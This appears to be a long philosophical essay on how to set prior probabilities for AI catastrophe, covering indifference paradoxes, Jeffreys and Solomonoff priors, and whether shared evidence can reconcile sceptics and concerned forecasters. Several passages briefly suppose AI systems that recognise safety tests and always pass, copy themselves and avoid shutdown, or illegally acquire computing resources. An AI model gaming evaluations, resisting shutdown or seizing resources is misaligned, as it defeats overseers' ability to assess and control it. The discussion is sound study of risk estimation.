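1. Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and let the other end fall anywhere on the circumference with equal probability. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the far arc. The answer is 1/3.
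2. Choose a radius, and let the chord cross it at right angles, at any distance from the centre with equal probability. A side of the triangle crosses halfway along, so the chord is longer if it crosses the inner half. The answer is 1/2.
3. Let the midpoint of the chord fall anywhere inside the circle with equal probability. The chord is longer if its midpoint lands in a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

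Each method spreads probability evenly over the same chords, and the answers differ because an even spread in one description is uneven in another. In *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, Gyenis and Rédei (2015) treat the paradox as a proof that renaming events in this way doesn't always preserve their probabilities. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel argues that the only two ways to resolve it are to show that Bertrand's words cover several questions, each with its own answer, or to treat them as one question and show which answer is right.

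The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the problem a simpler form. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to one foot. How likely is the next cube to have an edge of half a foot or less? Spreading probability evenly over edge lengths gives 1/2. But such a cube has faces of a quarter of a square foot or less, and spreading it evenly over face areas gives 1/4. The cube also has a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot or less, and spreading probability evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

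AI risk could have the same structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail, and each fails independently with the same unknown chance e. The risk of catastrophe is then e³, just as the volume of a cube is its edge cubed. Spreading belief evenly over e makes the average risk 25%, while spreading it evenly over e³ makes it 50%.

### An unknown risk

The difficulty doesn't depend on safeguards. Let r be the probability of catastrophe that someone with all the relevant evidence would assign. A person who has no idea what r is can spread their belief over its possible values, and their own credence in catastrophe is then the weighted average of those values. If they spread their belief evenly from 0 to 1, their credence is 50%.

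But people who study rare dangers often think in orders of magnitude, such as one in a hundred or one in a thousand. If the ignorant person spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude from one in a million to 1, each factor of ten gets a sixth of it. The density is

p(r) = 1 / (r × ln 1,000,000)

and the average is about 1/13.8, or 7%. The median is only 0.1%, because half the belief lies below one in a thousand. Nine-tenths of the average comes from the top sixth of the range, where the risk is above 10%.

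| What the person spreads belief over evenly | Average risk | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| The risk, from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Orders of magnitude of risk, from 1 in 1,000 | 14.5% | 3.2% |
| Orders of magnitude of risk, from 1 in a million | 7.2% | 0.1% |
| Orders of magnitude of risk, from 1 in a billion | 4.8% | 0.003% |
| Orders of magnitude of the chance of survival, from 1 in a million | 92.8% | 99.9% |

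Someone has to choose the lower limit, because without one the average falls to zero. The last row applies the third row's method to survival instead of catastrophe. An ignorant person has no reason to measure one in orders of magnitude rather than the other.

### Jaynes's symmetries

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought people should ask which changes of description make no difference to what they know, rather than which description is right. Their credences should be the same before and after any such change. If nothing they know sets one face of a die apart, for example, renumbering the faces makes no difference to what they know. The course notes *Indifferences and translation groups* explain that giving each face a probability of 1/6 is the only assignment that stays the same under every renumbering.

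Jaynes applied this to Bertrand's chord by imagining someone throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't give the size or exact position of the circle, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle shrinks or moves slightly. Only the second method passes that test, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague threw some straws, and the chord lengths were consistent with that answer.

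The same approach gives a prior for any positive quantity that people measure in units, such as a time t. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes through the derivation. If one person measures t in minutes and another in seconds, and both are ignorant, Jaynes says the same function p should describe both people's beliefs. So for every conversion factor q,

p(t) = q × p(qt)

and the only solution is p(t) = constant/t, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. Statisticians often call this the Jeffreys prior, after the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.

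A rule can remove the ambiguity that arises when the same quantity can be described in two ways. Suppose all we know is that the average wait for an AI catastrophe is between 10 and 100 years, so the yearly rate is between 1/10 and 1/100. How likely is the average wait to be under 55 years? Spreading belief evenly over waits gives 50%, while spreading it evenly over rates gives 91%. A probability density proportional to 1/t, where t is the average wait, gives 74%, and so does a density of the same form for the rate.

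But this derivation depends on units, and a probability has none, so it doesn't justify spreading belief over orders of magnitude of r. Norton also objects to the derivation itself, because the two people know that one number is always sixty times the other, and so their states of knowledge aren't quite alike.

His more serious objection is that a sufficiently ignorant person faces too many symmetries. Suppose we know only that r lies between 0 and 1. We could describe the risk by r′ = 1 − r instead. We could also use the r′ that satisfies

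(1 − r)² + (1 − r′)² = 1

In both cases r′, like r, runs from 0 to 1, and the formula that turns r into r′ also turns r′ back into r. Jaynes's approach then requires our beliefs about r and r′ to have the same form. Under the first formula, this means r is as likely to be below 50% as above it. The second formula pairs 50% with 13.4%, so r must be as likely to be below 50% as above 13.4%. Both can be true only if r has no chance of lying between 13.4% and 50%. Starting from 20% instead of 50% rules out everything from 40% to 80%, and continuing in this way can rule out every possible value.

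Ignorance gives no reason to exclude the second formula, even though nobody would naturally describe a risk that way. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that in a similar puzzle about mixing wine and water "the invariance group is too large" for any solution. Norton notes that the admission is missing from Jaynes's final book, where Jaynes writes instead that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a problem.

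We know which changes are irrelevant in the straw example because we know how people throw things. To estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in the same way, we would need to know which redescriptions of the future leave everything relevant unchanged, and that requires some understanding of what causes catastrophes.

### Maximum entropy and Jeffreys priors

Jaynes had another rule for people who know a little. They should consider all the sets of probabilities that fit what they know and choose the one with the highest entropy, which for a list of outcomes is

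H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If we know only that a die's long-run average is 4.5 rather than the usual 3.5, this rule gives a six a probability of about 35% and a one about 5%. It uses that information and assumes as little else as possible. If we know nothing, it gives each possibility the same probability.

Entropy depends on the list of outcomes, though. Suppose someone has learned that the probability of extinction is 10% and knows nothing else. If they list extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, the rule splits the remaining 90% equally between the last two, so catastrophe gets 55%. If they divide "neither" into futures where AI improves life and futures where it changes little, each of the three remaining outcomes gets 30%, and catastrophe gets 40%. The same problem arises with continuous quantities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*,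 conclude that maximum entropy handles Bertrand's chord problem no better than indifference does, and that it creates a new chord paradox. So anyone applying maximum entropy to AI would need a list of outcomes as well as a few facts about their probabilities.

Jeffreys found a more general formula that does survive a change of variable. It weights each possible value θ of an unknown quantity by

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

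where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how well the data one expects to collect could distinguish θ from values close to it. If we apply the formula to the edge of a cube and then convert to volumes, we get the same result as if we had started with volumes.

For the unknown chance r of an event in repeated trials, the formula gives

p(r) = 1 / (π√(r(1 − r)))

The average is still 50%, but the probability that r is below 1% is 6.4%, compared with 1% under an even spread. This prior adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record, while Laplace's rule adds one of each. After seventy safe years, it gives a 1/142 probability of catastrophe next year, about half the 1/72 from Laplace's rule.

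The weakness is that the prior depends on how someone plans to collect data. The version above assumes they will watch for a fixed number of years. If they will instead watch until the first catastrophe, the formula gives a constant divided by r√(1 − r), which puts so much weight near zero that the total is infinite. The total is still infinite after seventy safe years, and any sensible limit puts the chance of catastrophe next year at zero. Two people with the same ignorance and the same record would therefore disagree because they had different plans for when to stop watching. Both must also decide what counts as a trial, which AI's history doesn't settle.

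### Start with what explains the rest

In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer proposes assigning equal credences to the possibilities at the most explanatorily basic level. Causes are more basic than effects, earlier events than later ones, and parts than wholes. Belrose and Pope used this proposal to argue against counting goals.

His examples are persuasive. In one, somebody draws a marble from a bag that holds only red, blue and green ones, then switches a lamp on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The marble's colour explains whether the lamp is on, so each colour gets a credence of 1/3, and "on" gets 1/3 too. It would be odd to start with the lamp and give "on" 1/2. In another example, scientists put an artificial brain into one of four million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. Each state gets equal credence, so the chance that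 the brain is in pain is 2.5%, not the 1/3 that comes from dividing credence equally among pain, pleasure and neither.

The rule also applies to continuous quantities. Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. The chance that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over times, and 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds. Huemer chooses 2/3 because Sue's speed determines how long the trip takes. In his blog post *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, he recommends the same approach for the cube factory. The approach requires some knowledge of the case, however. If Sue had to arrive at a fixed time and drove at whatever speed that required, the time would explain the speed.

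Huemer's main purpose is to explain how people can learn from experience. Suppose an AI system will take 101 safety tests, and we give every possible sequence of passes and failures the same credence. After it has passed 100 tests, one remaining sequence ends in a pass and one in a failure, so our credence in another pass is still 1/2, and we have learned nothing from the first 100. Huemer replies that the system's underlying chance of passing explains the sequence, so we should spread our credence evenly over the possible values of that chance. This gives Laplace's rule, under which our credence in another pass is 101/102.

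The argument assumes that chances and laws of nature govern events. If laws only summarise events, as philosophers who follow David Hume believe, the events are more basic and we again can't learn from experience. But Gallow (2023) argues in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* that people who reject the Humean view can't both spread credence evenly over every possibility they recognise and match their credences to the chances. Huemer seems to avoid this problem by spreading credence evenly only over the possible chances, which then determine his other credences.

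Huemer also noticed that Laplace's rule gives no weight to strict laws, under which an event's chance is exactly 0 or 1. So he tried giving a probability of 1/4 to the event being necessary and 1/4 to its being impossible, and spreading the other 1/2 evenly over the chances in between. If each year counts as a trial for AI catastrophe, then after seventy safe years these weights make the chance of catastrophe in the next seventy 1.4%, compared with 49.6% under Laplace's rule. Huemer doesn't endorse these exact weights. They imply that someone who has seen a process produce a result once should be 83% sure of seeing it again, which he finds scarcely believable.

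Huemer's rule does help with the four layers of safety in Cappelen and colleagues' calculation. Which layers hold explains which of the five outcomes occurs, so the rule gives each layer equal credence of holding or failing. The chance that all four fail is then 6.25% rather than 20%. But the layers have causes too. A technical plateau might depend on the supply of electricity or data, and someone who knew this would have to apply the rule to those causes instead. Huemer admits that we often don't know the most basic level, and suggests using the deepest one we know of and revising our credences when we discover another. Applied at the most basic level, his rule would have us spread credence over arrangements of particles, and hardly any arrangement of the Earth's particles includes either people or computers. To choose a sensible level, we would need a causal account of how AI catastrophes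 happen.

### Favouring simple hypotheses

Under the standard rules of probability, an infinite list of possibilities can't be given equal shares. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, imagines infinitely many copies of a woman called Morgan, each with a serial number that she can't see. If all the numbers are equally likely, each has a probability of zero, though Morgan is certain to have one of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti accepted the zero probabilities and gave up the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many outcomes must add up like those of a finite list. The alternative is to let the probabilities shrink along the list, which requires a way to decide which possibilities come first.

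Many people would give simpler possibilities more credence. A commenter on *On Having No Clue* points out that this also limits the effect of splitting a possibility into more specific ones, because "extinction from an engineered virus" takes longer to specify than "extinction" and so deserves less credence.

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff made the idea exact. Represent everything one might observe as a string of zeros and ones, and consider all the computer programs that could print it. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior for a string x is

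P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ

with the sum running over all the shortest inputs that make the computer print something beginning with x. After a long run of zeros, a program that keeps printing zeros is shorter than one that prints ten million zeros and then ones, so Solomonoff's prior seems to favour another zero. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains why it may not. The length of a program depends on the language, and in a suitably strange language the program that switches to ones is the shorter of the two.

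Defenders appeal to the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x in language U. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every x. The proof is short. Anyone can run a program written in V on a machine for U by first adding a translator, and the translator has the same length whatever x is. As *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains before disputing it, the usual conclusion is that the choice of language stops mattering once there is enough evidence.

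But each bit in the translator doubles the possible difference, so a translator of 100 bits, which is tiny for software, allows the weights of the shortest programs to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that the order of choices matters. If we fix two languages first, the difference per bit disappears as the string gets longer, but if we fix the string first, somebody can pick languages that make the difference as large as they like. A forecast about the one future we will get is an example of the second case.

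*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the language matters only for short strings, and suggests starting with a long string that contains all our scientific knowledge. That is good advice, but it means no longer starting from ignorance. *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* suggests giving more credence to hypotheses that describe the world in natural terms, such as "green" rather than a word meaning "green until 2030 and blue afterwards". It is harder to say whether "goal" or "disempowerment" is natural in this sense.

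Nobody can compute Solomonoff's prior, because no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string. People can compute approximations, but Neth shows that two of these may disagree forever. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. One can define the same family of priors without mentioning program length, and they succeed because they give some weight to every computable possibility.

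To get a p(doom) this way, someone would have to choose a language, encode the history of the world in it, and add up the weights of all the programs that reproduce that history and then continue to a catastrophe. They would also need a way to recognise a catastrophe in a string of zeros and ones.

### Avoiding the worst case

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends equal credences by asking how wrong a person could turn out to be. One can measure inaccuracy by taking the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't), squaring these differences and adding them up. Someone with a credence of c in catastrophe and 1 − c in no catastrophe scores

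2(1 − c)² if catastrophe happens, and 2c² if it doesn't

A 1% credence in catastrophe scores 0.0002 if no catastrophe occurs and 1.96 if one does. A credence of 50% scores 0.5 either way, and every other credence can score worse than that. So a person who wants above all to avoid being badly wrong should choose 50%.

For a list of three outcomes, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither, the safest credences are 1/3 each, which score 0.67 whatever happens. The person's credence in catastrophe is then 2/3, which has a worst possible score of 0.89 on the two-outcome list of catastrophe and no catastrophe. The safest credences depend on the list, so before using Pettigrew's argument we would have to know which questions about AI we most want to avoid getting wrong.

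It also isn't clear why someone who knows nothing should care only about the worst case. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that such caution rules out learning from experience. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the problem with 1,000 ravens. If each could be black or white and every combination of colours gets equal credence, then after we see 100 black ravens, the chance that the other 900 are all black is 1 in 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁷¹. Pettigrew has since changed his position and now thinks that equal credences are rationally permitted but not required.

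### White's defence of indifference

The philosopher Roger White thinks critics have blamed the wrong principle for the famous paradoxes. His version of the principle of indifference says that two claims deserve equal credence if they are evidentially symmetrical, meaning that our evidence supports neither more than the other. He argues that the reasoning in the paradoxes goes wrong before anyone assigns a credence.

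On the short list for AI, extinction is symmetrical with no extinction, and on the longer list it is symmetrical with permanent disempowerment. If both judgments are right, disempowerment must be symmetrical with no extinction. But "no extinction" includes disempowerment and also every future that goes well, so the evidence must support it more than disempowerment alone. This contradiction arises without any mention of probabilities, so at least one of the original judgments of symmetry must be wrong.

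White's defence is clever, but it doesn't show which judgment to give up. It also assumes that symmetry carries over from one pair of claims to the next, which fails if we sometimes can't compare the evidence for two claims. A juror may be unable to say whether the evidence in one case is stronger than the evidence in a very different case, and a small extra clue in the first might not change that. The first case would then be on a par with the second both with and without the clue, but the two versions of the first case would not be on a par with each other. *Impermissive Bayesianism* also concludes that White's defence fails. *Is Imprecise Credence Rational?* (2008) summarises White's separate argument, which uses a coin, against replacing 1/2 with a range.

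Even if White is right, his principle gives a probability of AI catastrophe only once we know that the evidence is symmetrical. Most people who say they have no idea about AI haven't established that.

### Ignorance without a probability

Norton thinks that indifference and invariance are both correct, and that the contradictions come from insisting on probabilities. He describes someone waiting for a coded message about two outcomes, "land" and "sea", which could both be true. There are two code books, and each number means the opposite in one of what it means in the other, so number 6 is "sea" in the first and "not sea" in the second. If the recipient is completely ignorant, learning that they had the wrong book shouldn't change how strongly they believe message number 6, so they must believe "sea" and "not sea" equally.

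That seems to mean 50% each, but the same reasoning applies to "land and sea" and to "land or sea", and they can't all be 50% unless land and sea always go together. Norton concludes that complete ignorance has a single degree of belief, I, which applies to every claim that could be either true or false. Extinction, disempowerment, and "extinction or disempowerment" all get I. Since I isn't a number, these degrees of belief don't have to add up, and splitting an outcome doesn't change them. In Norton's view, a so-called ignorance prior expresses partial ignorance at best.

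Weatherson's related complaint is that principles of indifference confuse uncertainty with risk by treating someone who doesn't know the odds like someone betting on a fair coin.

Norton's account describes complete ignorance better than 50% does, but it is very hard to use. A person can't calculate an expected loss from I, or put it into Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. To replace I with a probability, they would have to know enough about AI to say which list of outcomes should get equal probabilities, and then they would no longer be completely ignorant.

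### Is any prior privileged?

The subjectivist view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Leonard Savage, is that no rule can pick out the right set of possibilities. Rational people keep their credences coherent and update them on evidence, but they may start with any coherent set. A prior expresses a person's assumptions about how the world works, and any assumptions strong enough to learn from will suit some worlds and mislead in others. Sterkenburg compares this to the basic result in machine learning that every learning method has built-in assumptions and will fail where they are false.

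A subjectivist can get a number from a person's opinion alone, without any facts about AI. This avoids all the paradoxes, since nobody claims that the number follows from ignorance. But it doesn't help a person who has no opinion, and it lets someone start at 99.9% or 0.001% for no reason.

Huemer thinks the consequences are worse than that, because whatever we conclude from evidence depends partly on the prior. If no prior is better than any other, no conclusion is either, and nobody could say a well-tested scientific theory is likely to be true. Subjectivists can answer that evidence supports a conclusion relative to certain assumptions, and that people who share those assumptions have good reason to agree. This answer works well for questions such as whether fire burns, where practically everyone starts from similar assumptions. But the sceptics and the concerned forecasters in Rosenberg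 and colleagues' study started from different assumptions about AI.

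## Can evidence make the choice of starting point unimportant?

Subjectivists usually answer the worry that people may start from any probability by saying that enough shared evidence will bring their estimates together. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know how often a bent coin lands heads. Ann uses Laplace's rule and starts at 50%. Ben starts at 1%, as if he had already seen 98 tosses, all tails.

| Tosses both have seen | Heads | Ann's probability of heads next | Ben's |
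|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 30.4% | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30.0% | 29.7% |

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version of this in 1962. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that two people who agree about which events have zero probability will eventually give similar probabilities to every future event.

Nielsen and Stewart examine the theorem's conditions in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. The two people must learn the same evidence, and it must keep coming until it settles every question at issue. Neither may give zero probability to something the other thinks possible. If Ben is certain that no AI could ever overpower humanity, for instance, nothing he learns will change his mind. Nielsen and Stewart object that this last condition assumes a great deal of initial agreement, and that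 rationality doesn't require it. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't specify how long agreement will take.

Only an AI catastrophe, or a very long future without one, would settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People have to decide what to do before then, so it matters how quickly incomplete evidence brings their estimates closer together.

### How strong must the evidence be?

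This is easiest to see in odds. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule becomes

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, divided by its probability if AI isn't. The table shows how three of the ignorance priors from the calculations with layers of safety would change after evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. The last two columns show the effect of much stronger evidence.

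| Prior | Odds before | Odds after a ratio of 3 | Credence after a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 100 | After a ratio of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 6.25% | 1 to 15 | 1 to 5 | 16.7% | 87.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.39% | 1 to 255 | 1 to 85 | 1.2% | 28.2% | 97.5% |

The odds in the top row are 255 times those in the bottom row before and after the evidence arrives, because the evidence multiplies both by the same number. This holds for evidence of any strength, as long as people agree on the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 widens the gap between these two people's probabilities from about 50 percentage points to about 74. Stronger evidence eventually brings the probabilities together only because neither can exceed 100%. Getting them within five points of each other takes a likelihood ratio of about 4,800, roughly the combined effect of eight independent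 pieces of evidence that each have a ratio of 3 and point the same way.

Reassuring evidence closes the gap in percentage points sooner. Three pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, would take 50% down to 3.6% and 0.39% down to 0.015%. But one person would still think catastrophe almost 250 times as likely as the other does, which matters a lot to anyone who multiplies the probability by billions of lives.

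### Evidence that can't choose between answers

Sometimes no amount of evidence can make the choice of starting point unimportant. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes imprecision, which comes from having too few cases and can be fixed by collecting more, from identification problems, which remain however many cases there are.

Suppose researchers inspect AI systems for a hidden fault, but one system in ten can't be opened. They find the fault in 10% of those they inspect. The share of all systems with the fault is then

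0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × (the share among uninspected systems)

which could be anything from 9% to 19%. Inspecting ten times as many systems won't narrow that range if a tenth of them still stay closed. Economists call this partial identification. The data, together with assumptions people find credible, narrow the answer to a set of values but not to a single one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls that set the sharp identification region, and it contains every value that could have produced the same data under those assumptions. Evidence will move Ann and Ben into the region from almost any starting point. Where they end up inside it depends on what each of them assumed about the closed systems.

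To get a single number, researchers have to add an assumption, such as that closed systems have the fault as often as open ones. Manski thinks they add such assumptions too readily, because other scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. When researchers start from different assumptions and confidently make contradictory predictions, he calls the result "dueling certitudes". Some public arguments about p(doom) fit this description.

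Danenberg (2025) states in *Bayesian Polarization* that, with a finite list of possibilities and an endless supply of similar evidence, people who give every possibility some credence will converge on the truth, unless another possibility predicts exactly the same evidence. Whether evidence can make differences in priors about AI catastrophe unimportant therefore depends on whether a doomed future and a safe one could have produced the same evidence so far.

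### Does a safe record fit both futures?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, argues that reasonable scientific frameworks can reach substantially different probabilities for an unprecedented catastrophe from the same evidence. It calls a probability canonical if all such frameworks would arrive at roughly the same figure. The chance that a huge asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, because each routine observation bears directly on whether an object is going to hit, so the data soon correct a bad prior.

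For AI, the author contrasts two ways of seeing the whole problem. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die of something anyway. Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an "Asteroid of Immortality", in which Bostrom's reasoning sounds like that of a cult. The author uses the pair only as an illustration and admits that they aren't rival forecasts. Bostrom's paper works out the best policy for values of p(doom) from 1% to 99%, without defending a particular one.

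According to the essay, another year without a catastrophe fits a framework that predicts doom as well as one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and everyone's odds stay the same. The author calls this evidential screening and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged.

This is true of only some pairs of theories. If one theory holds that the danger begins only when AI can outwit all of humanity, and another that it never begins, then a year without a catastrophe before that point is equally likely under both. *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two theories that evidence can distinguish, one with a 50% chance of catastrophe in each high-risk year and the other with a 5% chance. Twenty such years without a catastrophe are about 375,000 times as likely if the chance is 5%. The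 claim about a thousand years is also too strong. If superhuman AI had existed throughout, a theory that put the risk at 1% a year would have given a thousand years without a catastrophe a probability of about 0.004%.

Averaging over many theories need not produce a moderate figure, the author argues, using a simplicity prior like Solomonoff's. Suppose one cluster of theories makes the chance of doom 90% and another makes it 1%. If the first cluster's description is ten bits shorter in some framework, that cluster gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, and the average is 89.9%. In a framework where the second cluster's description is ten bits shorter, the average is 1.1%. Evidence that favours the safer cluster by 8 to 1 lowers the 89.9% only to 89.3%. The invariance theorem limits the difference in description length between frameworks to the length of the translation between them, but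 the author expects that translation to be very long.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The essay's appendix proves that if two frameworks agree on the likelihood ratios, their odds always differ by at most a factor set by the length of the translation between them. It also proves that if the evidence barely distinguishes the two clusters and the frameworks favour opposite ones, their overall probabilities of doom must stay far apart.

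But the appendix only defines evidential screening. Nobody has derived it from facts about AI, although the main text describes it as proving that more data can't help. We have to check whether it holds for each pair of theories, as the two examples above show.

A separate argument concerns the definition of doom. People often define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but a computer program that classifies simulated futures has to stop and give an answer at some point, and humanity could always recover (or collapse) afterward. The author correctly proves that any such program will misclassify some futures if whether a future counts as doom depends only on what happens in the endless long run. This is a problem for "permanent disempowerment" but not for "extinction by 2100", which has a deadline. The author also suspects that different frameworks would lead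 to different definitions of doom, even if the best definition of a given length were used in each, but leaves this as a conjecture and asks readers for help.

### One event, two readings

The essay's other main claim is that the same news can move risk estimates under the two frameworks in opposite directions. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many "zero-days", or previously unknown software flaws. Someone worried about alignment sees evidence that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control over it, and so raises their estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks in terms of surgery may see a warning that will get governments to act in time, and so lower their estimate.

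Both people can be rational. Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence drives two people further apart exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the less worried person and above 1 for the more worried one. This can happen even when they agree completely about what the evidence means. Danenberg gives an example about economic and immigration policy that works just as well with two questions about AI: whether it is hard to control, and whether governments will handle it badly.

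| Credence beforehand | Yes to both | Only hard to control | Only bad government | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 12.5% | 25% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Pessimist | 37.5% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |

The optimist's credence that AI is hard to control is 37.5%, and the pessimist's is 62.5%. Both then learn that the two questions have the same answer, but not what it is. They drop the middle columns and rescale the rest, so the optimist's credence falls to 25% and the pessimist's rises to 75%.

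Disagreement about what evidence means can matter far more than disagreement about the starting point. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 50% on whether an AI system is dangerous, and both think a safe system passes any given test 90% of the time. Ann thinks a dangerous system would pass half the time, while Ben thinks it would recognise every test and always pass. If the system passes twenty tests in a row, Ann's credence that it is dangerous falls to 0.0008% and Ben's rises to 89%.

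Most people would be less sure than Ann and Ben about how to read a test, and even a little doubt about that can cause a large disagreement. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) proves that, in any standard model of learning, an arbitrarily small doubt about what the signals mean can leave both people nearly certain they will end up far apart, even after endless shared data. Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on how much weight people give to the possibility that a signal's meaning is very different from what they expect. In one of the paper's examples, finding radioactive residue at three sites suggests that a country has a secret weapons programme, but finding it everywhere suggests that the instruments are wrong. A perfect score on every safety test could arouse suspicion in the same way.

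The 2026 essay models the gap between two frameworks as a random walk. For example, if each event either triples the ratio between two people's odds or cuts it to a third, the 255-fold gap in the earlier table is about five steps from agreement. If 40% of events widen the gap, the two people will take 25 events on average to agree, and if 49% do, they will take about 250. If 60% do, they have a 13% chance of ever agreeing.

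The random walk is a modelling choice, and the author has no data on what share of real events widen the gap. In the model, people can also keep interpreting events the same way forever, however badly their framework predicted earlier ones. A Bayesian who gives both frameworks some credence should move towards whichever predicts better, though real forecasters are sometimes stubborn.

### Everyday evidence about how AI works

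A commenter on the essay imagined aliens who see a meteor the size of the Moon coming towards their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. The aliens could use physics and geology to work out what would happen. The commenter thinks AI is similar, because people who argue about doom appeal to models of how algorithms, economies and governments work, and others check those models against what they know of the world. On this view, an ideal reasoner with endless patience could use information we already have to overcome any prior, perhaps by simulating a million civilisations that build superintelligence.

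The author agreed about the meteor because the aliens know the mechanism in that case, but people dispute the mechanism for AI. A lot of data doesn't help unless it discriminates between the hypotheses. If "doom through deceptive AI" and "safety through good institutions" both predict the present perfectly, the likelihood ratio between them is 1. More computing power can't supply the missing evidence. Even someone who knew the future position of every atom would still have to decide whether that arrangement counted as doom.

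The reply works only if the two theories predict the present equally well, which the commenter denies. The author concedes that frameworks predict some things better than others, but thinks each side can adopt the best available account of the present and attach its own forecast to it. People can do that, but they may lose their original reason for the forecast. Someone who expected doom because they thought training tends to produce AI with strange goals would need a new reason if they learned that it usually doesn't. The video-game experiment with the coin gave this sort of evidence about which goals training favours.

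So the commenter seems right that everyday evidence has a likelihood ratio other than 1. But its size is hard to agree on, because it depends on how far results from existing systems carry over to much more capable ones. Those future systems are like the ones nobody could open in the earlier example, except that they make up all of the cases we care about instead of a tenth. Without an assumption that connects them to the systems we can inspect, the identification region runs from 0% to 100%.

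### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree on precursors, observable events that would have to come before a catastrophe. Its examples are an AI system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own and, for a pandemic, sustained transmission between people. The camps must also agree in advance whether an event should raise or lower their estimates, because otherwise each could interpret it in its own favour.

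The sceptics and concerned forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 had already tried something similar, using questions they hoped would change their minds, most of which would be answered by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would make them more worried, while the concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one.

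For such a finding to count as evidence, each side has to write down beforehand how likely the finding is if a catastrophe is coming and how likely it is if one isn't. The first row below gives the groups' final medians, and the next two rows are invented.

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe beforehand | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of the finding if catastrophe is coming | 90% | 90% |
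| Chance of the finding if it isn't | 45% | 9% |
| Credence if evaluators find the capabilities | 33% | 1.2% |
| Credence if they don't | 4.3% | 0.013% |

Both groups agree on which way the finding would move their estimates, and it would surprise the sceptics more. If the finding occurs, the ratio of the concerned group's odds to the sceptics' falls from about 208 to about 42, but the gap between their probabilities grows from 20 to 32 percentage points. If it doesn't, the gap shrinks to about 4 points, but the ratio rises to 344. People planning such a test should therefore decide beforehand whether they want to narrow the gap in points or in odds.

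The model that finds zero-days doesn't test either framework, because neither made a prediction that it could contradict. People who expect such a discovery to make governments act could predict binding safety rules within a year of it. People who expect a loss of control could predict that no such rules will come, or that companies will keep losing control of their models despite them. The actions of governments and companies would then be evidence about which reading was right.

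Finding a precursor that matters to both sides is hard. In the 2023 study, the best questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while the best ones for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. One of the top questions was expected to close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

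Researchers who study consciousness have met the same problem. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes one of their joint tests of rival theories. It warns that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about an experiment designed for another theory, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. Looking for a test for which every theory makes a prediction can also push researchers towards side issues. The $100 million precursor may have this weakness, because someone who expects humans to hand over control gradually and legally wouldn't accept that an AI must steal computing power first.

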